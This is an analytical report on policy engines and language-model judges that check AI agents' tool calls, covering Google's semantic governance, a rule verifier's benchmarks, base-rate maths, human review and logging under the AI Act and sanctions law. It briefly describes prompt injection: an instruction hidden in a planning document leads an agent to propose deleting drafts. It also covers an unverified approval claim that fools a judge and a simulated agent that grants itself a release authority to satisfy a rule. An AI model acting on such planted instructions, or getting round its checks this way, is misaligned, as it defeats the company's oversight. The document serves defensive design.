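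Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's main example. A finance team has an agent with tools for finding and reading shared files, sending email and deleting drafts. Its only policy is that, until the company releases its quarterly earnings, the agent may send the results only to addresses at example.com, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The judge allows an email to the company's controller but denies one to an outside investor with a copy to a personal Gmail address. In the last case, an attacker has hidden an instruction in a planning document, and after reading it the agent's model proposes to delete the drafts in a folder called Forecasts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

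Only one element of this policy needs a judge. Code can compare each address with example.com and look up the release date, but a person or a language model has to read the email to tell whether it contains unreleased results. For example, the sentence "we'll beat last year by a fifth" reveals results without repeating any figure from the accounts, so a search for confidential numbers would miss it.

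### Missing facts and vague wording

Google warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a probabilistic model, and recommends testing a policy in "dry run" mode, which logs verdicts without blocking anything. It also says the policies complement but don't replace a company's disclosure controls and legal reviews.

The judge decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so the company has to write facts such as the date of its earnings release into the instructions. If the company postpones the release and nobody updates the instructions, the judge will apply the wrong date.

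The engine doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it produces them. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a streamed model call results in an error or no verdict. A company that relies on the judge to enforce a legal prohibition must therefore prevent all its agents from streaming, or it loses complete mediation.

One of Google's examples shows how easily a judge can accept an unverified claim. A rule forbids the agent to start a marketing campaign without explicit approval from a manager. The user writes that a named vice-president has approved the 50,000-dollar budget, and the judge allows the call because the conversation now documents an approval, even though nobody has checked with the vice-president. This may be good enough for a marketing budget, but a user could get round a sanctions ban in the same way by claiming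 to have a licence.

Google Cloud also advises customers to write rules with hard numbers, because a language model handles "$50 limit" better than "reasonable" or "expensive". One of its example rules limits cloud servers to two regions and 72 hours. Cedar could test both conditions, and its verdicts wouldn't vary. Vague wording gives a company a reason to use a language model as the judge, but it is also the wording the model handles worst. A company can rewrite its own vague rules, but if it replaced "significant harm" in the AI Act with a number, it would no longer be testing what the Act forbids. It also can't give the judge much guidance on such a term, because a policy can have at most 5,000 characters, far fewer than the Commission's guidelines on Article 5.

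### A verifier for hundreds of rules

Google's judge writes out a reason for each verdict, which takes time when many rules apply. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) estimate that a New York City chatbot for businesses was subject to more than 2,000 distinct rules. Putting all the rules into the agent's prompt works badly. In one test they cite, the share of instructions that models followed fell from above 90% with one instruction to below 60% with six.

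Their own verifier, the VFM, processes the conversation and the proposed action once and then answers a separate yes-or-no question for each rule. With x for the conversation, t for the proposed reply or tool call and cᵢ for a question, it computes

(x, t, cᵢ) → (pᵢ(yes), pᵢ(no), pᵢ(n/a))

The three probabilities add up to 1. "Yes" means the action satisfies the rule. The VFM calculates each answer independently of the other questions, so adding a rule doesn't change the existing verdicts. On a single Nvidia H100 processor, the larger version of the VFM answered 1,000 questions about a text of some 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in 1.81 seconds. That is slower than C-Trace's coded predicates, which took microseconds, but fast enough to run before an agent acts.

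Each question has to be specific. The VFM can test whether a reply cites the regulation it applies, but not whether it complies with all securities law, so someone still has to divide the provision into elements, as for a coded rule. An answer of "N/A" is ambiguous, because it can mean either that the rule doesn't apply or that the text contains too little to decide. A policy engine should allow the action in the first case and return "undecided" in the second. Pitis and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the rule's precondition holds.

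They tested the VFM on 52 questions drawn from the AI Act's transparency article, the GDPR's article on what people must be told when a company collects their data, an American rule for brokers, an American health-privacy rule and the payment-card industry's security standard. GPT-5.4 answered the same questions for comparison:

| Test | VFM | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act, the GDPR and the brokers' rule | 88.8% correct | 83.9% correct |
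| Healthcare and payments, adding the other two sources | 77.7% correct | 75.5% correct |

The comparison favours the VFM because Pitis and colleagues had trained it on 2,247 examples labelled in the same way. It could learn from them when the benchmark treats a rule as applicable, whereas GPT-5.4 had to infer this. The second row only partly tests unfamiliar law, since 496 of its 951 items concern rules from the first group in a new setting. Language models wrote the conversations and drafted the labels. Of the 52 questions, 34 come from provisions that impose duties to inform people, and a good score on whether a reply contains a required notice is weak evidence that a judge can recognise a forbidden manipulation.

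People also found the questions hard. Three of the paper's authors labelled 75 items without seeing the benchmark's answers, and each pair agreed on only 65% to 73% of them. Many of their disagreements with the benchmark were about whether a rule applied at all. When they relabelled contested items with the conditions for applying the rules in front of them, most disagreements disappeared. Much of the apparent vagueness therefore came from incomplete instructions, which a company can also correct when a language model is the judge.

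Results on real conversations are less encouraging. Pitis and colleagues used 50 recorded calls in which an assistant checks a patient's insurance benefits, and questions about them, such as whether the assistant asked for a reference number. Even after training for this task, their larger models judged 19% to 26% of violations to be compliant, usually with high confidence. Human review of the 30% of calls with the least certain verdicts raised the share of violating calls caught from 84.7% to only 87.4%. Pitis and colleagues recommend such verifiers for monitoring and escalating cases, but advise against relying on them alone for enforcement. They haven't tested an agent that tries to deceive the verifier.

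### When forbidden payments are rare

Even a better judge would produce mostly false alarms if few actions are forbidden. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agent proposes 10,000 payments, of which 10 are forbidden. The judge catches 90% of the forbidden payments and wrongly blocks 2% of the lawful ones:

| | Judge denies | Judge allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden payments | 9 | 1 | 10 |
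| Lawful payments | about 200 | about 9,790 | 9,990 |

The judge misses one violation and denies about 209 payments, only 9 of them correctly. A denial is therefore right about 4% of the time. With b for the share of payments that are forbidden, c for the share of those the judge catches and f for the share of lawful payments it blocks,

share of denials that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f) = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.01998) ≈ 4.3%

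If the judge caught all ten forbidden payments, the share of blocked payments that are forbidden would rise only to about 5%. If it instead blocked 0.1% of lawful payments rather than 2%, that share would rise to 47%. A company choosing a judge for rare violations should therefore first check how often it blocks lawful actions.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how many of a judge's denials are right. This judge gives the right verdict on 98% of payments, but a program that allowed every payment would be right on 99.9%. The VFM's 88.8% doesn't show how many of its denials would be right in use either, because it comes from a benchmark in which violations are far more common than among a company's payments.

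A judge blocks more lawful actions when it has more rules to check. Suppose it tests each action against 1,000 rules and, for each rule, wrongly finds a violation in one of every 1,000 lawful actions. If these errors are independent, it will block 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of lawful actions. In practice the errors probably cluster on unusual actions, which would lower the figure.

### The dispute over repeatable verdicts

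Suppose an authority asks a company why its agent made a certain payment two years ago. If a coded rule allowed the payment, an auditor can load the old version of the rule, enter the logged facts, get the same verdict and see which condition produced it. If a language model judge allowed it, the log contains a verdict and a reason. In Google's sample log entry, the reason given for allowing a refund is that it matches the user's request and meets a rule about the length of order numbers. But the model wrote that explanation itself, and a second run may produce a different verdict. Such a judge does not meet Kaptein and colleagues' requirement that identical inputs always give identical outputs.

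Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a Google demonstration in which a customer with a $149 order tells an AI agent to refund $10,000. An attacker can override a prompt that forbids such a refund, and a model update can change how the model responds to the prompt. Google therefore enforces the refund limit with fixed checks outside the model, in a component it calls the Semantic Gateway. Using a separate language model as the judge would remove only part of this weakness, because the judge also reads text that an attacker may have written, and its operator may also update it.

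A company could make the judge more consistent by freezing its model and switching off the random choices in its output, but some variation may remain. Pitis and colleagues ran another judge, Google's Gemma, three times in what they call deterministic runs, and its scores still varied slightly.

Repeatability is also of limited value, because errors repeat too. AWS's faulty refund rule would deny a refund of exactly $500 every time. Code's greater advantage is that a lawyer can read the rule and work out which actions it will deny. A frozen language model might consistently deny one email and allow another that differs only in its greeting, and nobody could predict this from the rule.

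The case for using a language model as a judge is that many legal terms are too open-textured for code to test, and that measurable substitutes can be as crude as Wu and Gong's keyword filter. Rubrik, a data-security company, argues that fixed rules can't interpret natural language, according to Help Net Security's *Rubrik SAGE enables semantic governance for enterprise AI agents at scale* (2026). Its product, SAGE, uses a small language model to apply instructions such as "Do not give financial advice". Such a judge can recognise financial advice that never uses the word "advice". But the law may define financial advice more narrowly or more broadly than everyday speech does, so recognising it in the everyday sense doesn't establish whether it meets the legal definition.

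If a lawyer approves a coded threshold for a vague legal term, the company has chosen an interpretation that it can defend or correct. A language model used as a judge interprets the term afresh for every call, possibly in different ways, and nobody at the company may be able to say which interpretation it applied.

### A model drafts the rule and code applies it

A common compromise is to use the language model before the agent runs. The model drafts the rule, a person approves it, and code applies it. AgentCore, for example, converts ordinary language to Cedar. The verdicts are repeatable, and people can test the rule for errors before it affects anyone. How well this works depends on how complete the draft is and how closely the person checks it.

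An earlier design, *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025), gives some evidence on the drafting. It used language models to extract security rules from a company's design documents for two applications, one for human resources and one for a security team. A second model checked each extracted rule. The software then combined the rules with examples from the documents in a prompt, which security engineers could approve, reject or amend. Unlike in the compromise, a language model also applied the finished rules, labelling each input and output as permitted or not, with a short justification.

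The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the rules that engineers had identified for the human-resources application and 19.4% of those for the security application. No other model found more than 18% for either application. When GPT-4o applied the finished prompts to 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application, it classified between 68% and 73% correctly. Kholkar and Ahuja call this highly effective as a first line of defence. That is generous, because random guessing between two labels would be correct about half the time. Newer models may well do better.

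The engineers asked for only minimal changes to the two policies before deployment. This suggests that the rules in the drafts were sound, but it is weaker evidence that no rules were missing, because a reviewer can judge a written rule fairly quickly but can find an omission only by going back to the source.

Rewriting a rule can also change its effect. On DynaBench, a set of 543 conversations with about 14 rules each, Pitis and colleagues gave Gemma the rules first in their original wording and then as narrower yes-or-no questions drafted by GPT-5.4. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (P) with the share of violations caught (R):

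F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Gemma's score fell from 0.922 with the original rules to 0.807 when they were rewritten as questions. The questions may have changed the rules' meaning, or there may have been more chances for a false alarm because there were more questions. Turning a rule into code changes it more drastically than turning it into a list of questions, so the person who approves the code should test it on cases with known answers. Wiles accepted three wrong translations out of four by reading alone.

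Having a model code a rule can't make a vague term precise. To code the ban on "untargeted" scraping of faces, the model must choose a substitute for "untargeted", perhaps a limit of 1,000 images. Once someone has approved that number, colleagues may mistake it for the law. It would be more useful for the model to flag that the term needs a decision. Rubrik says SAGE identifies ambiguous rules and suggests refinements to administrators before a violation occurs.

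### Dividing a rule between code and a judge

A company can also have code test the clear elements of a rule and use a language model to judge only the rest. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes an agent that runs programs, where fixed rules provide a fast path for checking commands and a language model also vets them. Google notes that no detector catches every attack, so separate fixed rules restrict the web addresses the agent can open.

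Applied to the earnings policy, the division looks like this, with m for an email and J for the judge's answer to whether it contains unreleased results:

deny(m) = before release ∧ outside recipient(m) ∧ J(m)

The engine tests the date and the addresses first and calls the judge only if both conditions hold. Most internal mail never reaches the judge, so the judge can't wrongly block it. The same approach makes the judge's denials more accurate in the payment example. Suppose code can clear 9,500 payments to well-known suppliers, and all 10 forbidden payments are among the remaining 500. With the same error rates, the judge wrongly blocks about 10 payments and correctly blocks 9, so nearly half of its denials are right. Its error rates would probably rise somewhat, because the remaining payments are harder to judge.

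The judge shouldn't be able to reverse a denial that code can establish alone. Google's semantic policies follow this principle, adding to ordinary access controls without overriding them. In the earnings policy, however, the judge still decides whether an email to an outsider may go out, and a cleverly worded email could mislead it. If a leak would be serious enough, the company can remove the judge from the policy and forbid this agent to email any outsider before the earnings release. Code can enforce that stricter rule, but the rule will also block harmless emails.

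## What the system does when the engine cannot decide

Neither code nor a language-model judge can settle every case. Suppose the agent proposes to pay 18,400 euros to a supplier that nobody has screened. The sanctions rule returns "undecided", but the enforcement point must still either release the payment or hold it. The company therefore has to choose in advance what happens when a rule returns "undecided".

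### When a missing fact matters

The engine can sometimes reach a verdict even when a fact is missing. A company breaches the sanctions ban only if the payee is listed and no licence covers the payment. If the screening database is down but a valid licence covers the payment, the payment is lawful whether or not the payee is listed. The Rego rule shown earlier would still return "undecided", because it accepts a licence only after screening has marked the payee as listed. A better rule would return "undecided" only if the missing fact could change the verdict.

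*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. A heuristic check, such as a search for suspicious words, can return "presumably violated" but never "violated". When several checks examine the same action, the system uses the worst verdict. The operator chooses whether the system refuses a presumed violation or refers it to a person. Having two uncertain verdicts instead of one would be useful in sanctions screening, where a payee whose name resembles a listed person's deserves more suspicion than one nobody has looked up.

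### Four responses

| Response | What happens to the payment | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | The engine denies it | A breach would be serious and a delay cheap | It blocks lawful payments too |
| Ask a person | The enforcement point holds it until an employee answers | The employee can find the missing fact | The employee may approve without checking |
| Allow with a duty attached | The engine releases it, and somebody must complete a task by a deadline | The law permits the action on condition of a later step, such as a report | If the law forbids the payment, the duty comes too late |
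| Allow and audit later | The engine releases it and records the facts for an auditor | The company can reverse the action | The auditor finds a breach only after it has happened |

A company can also fail closed when the engine itself breaks down. Kaptein and colleagues consider this the only acceptable default where regulation demands guarantees. They recommend backup capacity and time limits after which the action is blocked. However, one outage can then stop every agent in the company.

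AgenticRei can attach a duty to a permission and track the duty's deadline, but completing the duty doesn't make a forbidden payment lawful. Neither does allowing the payment and auditing it later. When the engine can't decide whether a legal prohibition applies, the practical choice is therefore usually between denying the action and asking a person.

### What a refusal costs

A denial is less of a problem if the agent can finish its task another way. Kekatos and colleagues tested this with a simulated planner that had to choose a medical facility for an urgent casualty and send the casualty's record there. Some facilities weren't allowed to have the record, and others could receive it only with a release authority from command. The planner was a fixed program, not a language model, and had the travel times but not the rules. If the software rejected a facility, the planner tried the next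 one. If an authority was missing, the planner requested it and tried again.

| Over 400 runs | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke a rule | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Runs that delivered the record | 100% | 85.0% |

The software refused at least one call in 308 runs. In 80.5% of those, the planner then delivered the record lawfully. In the other 60, it gave up because it could not reach any permitted facility. Recovery took a median of only two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning.

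These results show how much correct denials hinder the planner, not how much denials under uncertainty would. The engine never lacked a fact, because its checks read the same simulated world in which Kekatos and colleagues counted the violations. No presumed violation occurred, so it made no difference whether the software refused such cases or sent them to a person. The planner also recovered so often partly because its program contained a suitable response to each kind of refusal.

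A smaller test used a real language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 12 runs per condition. When an attacker's instruction was present, the model reached the forbidden state in 6 runs without checks and in none with them. Refusals can be frequent even when few runs would end in a violation. Without the attack, the model reached the forbidden state in 1 of 12 unchecked runs, but the software refused an average of 4.6 calls per run when the checks were on.

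### The cost rule

A company can compare the expected costs of allowing and denying an undecided payment. Let p be the probability that the payment is a breach, C the cost of a breach and F the cost of a false block. The engine should deny if

pC > (1 − p)F

which is the same as p > F / (C + F).

Suppose that 2% of payments to unscreened suppliers are forbidden, that a breach costs 500,000 euros, and that blocking a lawful payment costs 5,000 euros in penalties and lost business. Allowing the payment has an expected cost of 0.02 × 500,000 = 10,000 euros, and denying it has an expected cost of 0.98 × 5,000 = 4,900 euros, so the engine should deny it. Denial has the lower expected cost whenever the probability that the payment is forbidden exceeds 5,000 / 505,000, or about 1%.

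Asking a person may be cheaper than either. Suppose a review costs 30 euros, and the reviewer approves 10% of forbidden payments and rejects 5% of lawful ones:

| Response | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.02 × 500,000 | €10,000 |
| Deny | 0.98 × 5,000 | €4,900 |
| Ask a careful reviewer | 30 + 0.02 × 0.10 × 500,000 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 5,000 | €1,275 |
| Ask a reviewer who approves everything | 30 + 0.02 × 500,000 | €10,030 |

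With these figures, a reviewer who approves more than about 46% of forbidden payments is worse than automatic denial.

The company will rarely know p this precisely. If it has checked 200 similar suppliers and found no listed person among them, the true share could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). That is above the 1% threshold, so that record wouldn't justify allowing the payment.

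Choosing C is a more serious difficulty. If the company counts only a likely fine of 2,000 euros, the threshold rises to 5,000 / 7,000, or 71%, and the rule would release a payment that is 70% likely to be illegal. C has to include the harm to other people, which is hard to price, and even then the rule treats the prohibition as a cost to weigh against other costs. The rule is a reasonable way to choose between holding and reviewing a payment, but a poor reason to release one that the company believes is probably illegal.

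### A budget for violations

Kaptein and colleagues apply a similar trade-off to all of a company's agents together. They write v for the probability that a task ends in a violation, u for the value of the task and B for the company's risk budget. The company should then

maximise E[Σ u] subject to E[Σ v] ≤ B.

In their example, B = 0.1 means that the company tolerates an expected 0.1 violating tasks at any moment. If every task takes an hour and the agents work round the clock, this allows 2.4 violations a day, or about 876 a year.

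The best argument for a budget is that any company that lets its agents act accepts some risk of violations, whether or not it writes down a number. As Kaptein and colleagues point out, an engine can guarantee no violations by blocking every task, but then the agents accomplish nothing. A stated budget lets managers compare the agents' expected error rate with that of human staff and notice when it rises. Authorities also often consider the quality of a company's precautions when they set a penalty.

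A legal prohibition, however, applies to each payment separately. Obeying it 999 times does not make it legal to break it on the thousandth payment, and a written quota may show that managers foresaw breaches and accepted them. The formula also counts the value of tasks that break the law. If B is 2, the company could let through two payments it knows to be illegal, and would do best to choose the most profitable ones. The cost rule avoids this result because it never counts an unlawful payment as a benefit. Kaptein and colleagues do not specify which tasks to stop when the budget runs out, so the engine might allow a payment in the morning and deny an identical one in the afternoon.

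I think a budget is defensible as a limit on mistakes, but not as permission to break the law. The engine should deny every payment it has established is a breach, however much of the budget remains. The company can still estimate how many violations its checks will miss, and tighten those checks if the estimate is too high.

### When human approval adds judgement

Human approval helps when the employee reviewing the request can find out something the engine can't. The employee can phone the supplier, ask for its share register and notice an evasive answer. The approval request should therefore state the open question, such as "Does anyone on the sanctions list own part of Harbour Parts?", instead of just asking the employee to approve 18,400 euros. The employee answers that question but can't waive the ban.

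When there are too many requests, reviewers start approving them routinely. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer who has a lot of context to read and little time may be no more than a rubber stamp. They offer no measurements. Suppose agents propose 10,000 payments a day and the engine can't decide 5% of them. The company then has to review 500 payments a day. At five minutes each, that takes about 42 hours, the daily work of more than five full-time employees. A single employee would have less than a minute for each request.

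Even a careful reviewer may consider only the action shown on the screen. Kaptein and colleagues note that the steps before it may already contain a violation. They add that an attacker can steer an agent to the approval stage through steps that each look harmless.

Even a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of the held payments if only 2% of them are forbidden, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. A better test is to mix in invented requests with known answers and count how many forbidden ones the reviewer approves. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing the cases in which people override the system.

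A person must give the approval before the action takes effect. Kekatos and colleagues found that their agent had access to the tool that granted release authorities, so it could grant itself one and satisfy the rule. They fixed this by counting only authorities issued by someone other than the agent. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, classifies approvals by whether they could hold the action before it took effect. An employee's signature added after the bank has paid may be a useful record, but it didn't control the payment.

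Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the application dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products covered by Annex I. A supplier-payment agent probably isn't high-risk, but the standard is still sensible.

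Compliance with human oversight requirements is difficult to prove. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* calls for a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. These items show that a procedure exists, but a deployer could provide all of them even if its reviewer approved everything.

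### Auditing an incomplete log

If the company allows an undecided action, or can't intercept it at all, an auditor has to judge it later, often from an incomplete log. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, developed an algorithm for this, called reduce. Given a log L and a rule φ, it returns the part of the rule that the log can't settle:

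reduce(L, φ) = ψ

The algorithm replaces each statement in the rule with "true" or "false" if the log is enough to determine which, and leaves the other statements in place.

One of their examples comes from HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. In simplified form, a clinic may send a patient's health information only if the recipient is the patient's doctor (D) and the purpose is treatment (T), or if the patient has consented beforehand (K):

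lawful = (D ∧ T) ∨ K

Suppose a clinic's agent leaves this log:

```
09:00  Alice consents to the clinic sending her record to Dr Bell
10:00  Agent sends Alice's record to Dr Bell, purpose "second opinion"
11:00  Agent sends Ben's record to Dr Cole, purpose "care planning"
```

The log contains every consent, and the staff directory lists Dr Cole as Ben's doctor. For Alice's record, K is true, so the whole condition is true and no question remains. For Ben's record, D is true and K is false:

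(true ∧ T) ∨ false = T

The algorithm therefore returns one question about Ben: is "care planning" a form of treatment? If a privacy officer answers yes, the disclosure was lawful; otherwise, the clinic broke the rule. The algorithm also keeps the original rule for any messages that later entries reveal.

The result depends on how complete the log is. If the clinic stores consents in another system, the software can't tell whether Ben consented, so K is unknown and the remaining condition is T ∨ K. The auditor can then settle the case by finding a consent, without deciding what counts as treatment. If the directory instead shows that Dr Cole isn't Ben's doctor, and the log rules out consent, the condition is false and the software finds the violation without the auditor's help.

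Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes, that answering the remaining questions gives the same result as applying the original rule however the log grows, and that none of those questions can already be answered from the log. These guarantees don't cover false entries. If nobody has tagged a message as containing health information, the algorithm won't examine it.

Garg and colleagues estimate that software can settle every statement in 17 of HIPAA's 84 disclosure clauses and at least 80% of the statements in another 24, with the remaining statements left to people. The conference version, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), reports that the algorithm ran fast enough on simulated logs for practical use.

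Garg and colleagues designed the algorithm for later audits. It can also run as each event occurs if it has all the relevant past records and the rule contains no future duties or terms that need human judgement. The questions it leaves unanswered would make good approval requests, because the reviewer would have to consider only what the software couldn't establish.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one missing field in a log format can make a whole class of rules undecidable. If the format has no field for approvals, an auditor can never determine from the log whether anybody approved a payment, however many other events it records. The company therefore has to choose the fields before the agent starts work.

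### What a record of "allow" proves

A record of an "allow" verdict can show which payment the agent proposed, which facts and rule version the engine used, and when it returned the verdict. This is evidence that the company ran a check, but it doesn't prove that the payment was lawful. A court or authority decides that from the law and the actual facts, and it can find a breach even if the engine applied its rule correctly. In the case of B's nephew, the record would accurately show a blocked share of 30%, but B might still control the nephew's shares. The record also doesn't prove that the bank carried out the approved payment, unless the company also keeps the bank's confirmation.

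A log's value as evidence also depends on who could have changed it. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone with access can alter an entry unnoticed. At the second, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At the third, each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone later alters an entry, the hash that follows no longer matches. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without relying on the company's system. In their tests, checking actions before execution and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But protection against tampering doesn't ensure that an entry was accurate when it was written, and a company that controls the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate the hashes unless it had given a copy of the latest hash to somebody else.

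Records can also count against the company. If the engine returned "undecided" and an employee approved the payment three seconds later, the log shows that the company was warned and probably didn't investigate. A record of a real investigation may help the company, particularly if the prohibition covers only knowing breaches or the authority has discretion over the penalty.

A company that buys an engine remains responsible for its agent, although it may have a contractual claim against the vendor if the engine was defective. An employee who approves a forbidden payment may also be personally liable under some laws. Nian and colleagues recommend recording the full chain from the user through the agent and its tools to the outside service, including any human approval. The record helps the company find the fault, but a faulty component isn't in itself a defence.

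The AI Act requires much less than such a record. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for certain remote biometric identification systems: the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It doesn't mention a policy engine's verdicts or the reasons for them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the same application dates for logging as for human oversight.

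Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya. Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) sets out the same minimum for providers, subject to other laws. Six months may be far too short for a sanctions case, because an investigation can begin years after the payment. But keeping everything for longer means storing more personal data. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that the company always retain the data about its verdicts, and keep the content of messages and documents under stricter controls, for use only when somebody investigates an incident.

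## Changes in the law and the delay before they are enforced

A correct rule in a policy engine can become wrong if a legislature, an agency or a court changes the law and nobody updates the code. A log can show which version of the rule the engine applied, but that version may already have been out of date.

### The law's timeline and the engine's

A legislature or agency adopts a new prohibition and publishes it officially. The prohibition becomes part of the law when it enters into force, but some of its provisions may bind people only from a later application date. The authority may later suspend the prohibition, or a court may interpret it differently from how companies had read it.

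A policy engine cannot enforce a change in the law until the company updates the engine's rules. Somebody at the company has to notice the change, a lawyer has to read it, and a programmer has to code and test the new rule. The company then distributes the rule to all its engines, some of which may keep using a cached copy of the old one, stored locally to save time.

Write p for the date of official publication, a for the date from which the change matters, and d for the number of days between publication and the moment when the last engine applies the new rule. The engine is then late by

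delay = max(0, p + d − a)

If the change is a new ban, the delay causes missed violations. If the change lifts a ban, it causes false blocks. For a company that needs seven days, some recent changes come out like this:

| Change | Published | Matters from | Delay | Error meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New EU bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 24 July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | None | None |
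| EU postponement of high-risk duties | 24 July 2026 | 2 August 2026, when the first duties would have begun | None, with two days to spare | None |
| A typical sanctions listing | Day 0 | Day 0 | 7 days | Missed violations |
| US export rule on affiliates | 30 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 8 days | Missed violations |
| Suspension of that rule | 12 November 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 9 days | False blocks |

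The company could start work before a change in the law is published, since drafts and announcements usually come earlier. But a draft may be revised, and an announced change may never become law.

### The Omnibus and the AI Act

The Digital Omnibus on AI amends the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The EU published the final text in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. It entered into force on 27 July, the third day after publication.

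The Omnibus rewrote parts of Article 113 of the AI Act, which sets the application dates:

| Provision | Earlier date | Date since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | None, because the bans are new | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
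| High-risk duties for the products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The earlier date in the last row comes from FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

The two new bans therefore became part of the Act 128 days before they applied. Official sources don't always distinguish entry into force from application. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explanation by the Slovenian regulator, says the bans "come into force" on 2 December, which is actually the day they began to apply. A programmer who set the engine to enforce them from 27 July, when the Omnibus entered into force, would have started too early. This would hardly matter for child sexual abuse material, which criminal law already forbids, but the engine might have denied some requests for intimate images by citing a ban that did not yet apply. The European Commission's *AI Act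 ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that this ban began to apply on 2 December.

The postponed duties could have caused a longer error. Suppose a company uses an agent to rank job applicants. In spring 2026, its compliance staff write a rule, based on the AI Act, that denies every call to the ranking tool from 2 August 2026 unless the company has completed the steps the Act requires for high-risk systems. The date was correct when they wrote it. If nobody updated the rule after 24 July, the engine would deny lawful calls for 487 days, from 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2027, unless the company completed the steps sooner.

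The company may well choose to complete them early, but it should then record the rule as its own policy, not as a legal requirement.

Reading the new regulation doesn't guarantee the right date either. One of its recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, gives 2 August 2026 as the initial date for the high-risk duties to explain why the EU was changing it. A language model that searched the document for a date could easily pick that one. The articles are also hard to read because they are mostly instructions to replace parts of another law. The readable version is the consolidated text, which merges the AI Act with its amendments. EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* identifies the current one as 02024R1689-20260727, which was retrieved through a programming interface. The last eight digits are the version's date, so a program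 can check each day whether a newer one exists. Consolidated texts have no legal force, so a lawyer should still compare the dates with the Official Journal.

An engine may also need more than a date to tell whether a rule applies. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the duties begin only if its design later changes significantly. According to a recital, later units of the same type and model take the first unit's date if the design is unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An engine that enforced the high-risk duties would have to look up when the first unit reached the market and whether the design has changed significantly since. The bans in Article 5 have no such exception for older systems.

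The meaning of the new bans may also change after they start to apply. The Commission's guidelines on them are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Companies therefore have to code the bans before the guidelines are final, and a breach can already cost them up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover.

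### Sanctions lists

Sanctions authorities give no such notice, because a person with four months' warning of a listing would move their money. An OFAC listing normally takes effect immediately, and an EU listing usually takes effect on the day of publication or the day after.

Suppose OFAC lists a supplier at 10:00 and the company downloads the list at midnight. For fourteen hours, the engine allows payments to that supplier. OFAC can impose civil penalties for those payments even if the company didn't know they broke the rules, though updating the list promptly may count in its favour. When OFAC removes a name, the engine keeps blocking lawful payments until the next download, which can be up to a day later.

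The company can shorten the delay after a new listing far more easily than the delay after a new statute, because a listing changes only the data and nobody has to interpret, code or test anything. A program can check for a new list every few minutes, rescreen all suppliers and recheck which companies the listed persons own. Most of the remaining delay comes from the screening, since somebody may have to decide whether a supplier with a similar name is the listed person.

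### The affiliates rule

The American export-control rule on affiliates has changed status repeatedly. BIS, the export-control agency, keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom exporters need a licence to send certain goods. The affiliates rule extends this requirement to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties, much as OFAC's 50 percent rule does for sanctions.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule expanding the application of its export control restricted party lists on 29 September 2025, with immediate effect, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). Exporters therefore had no time to prepare before the rule took effect. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it a day later.

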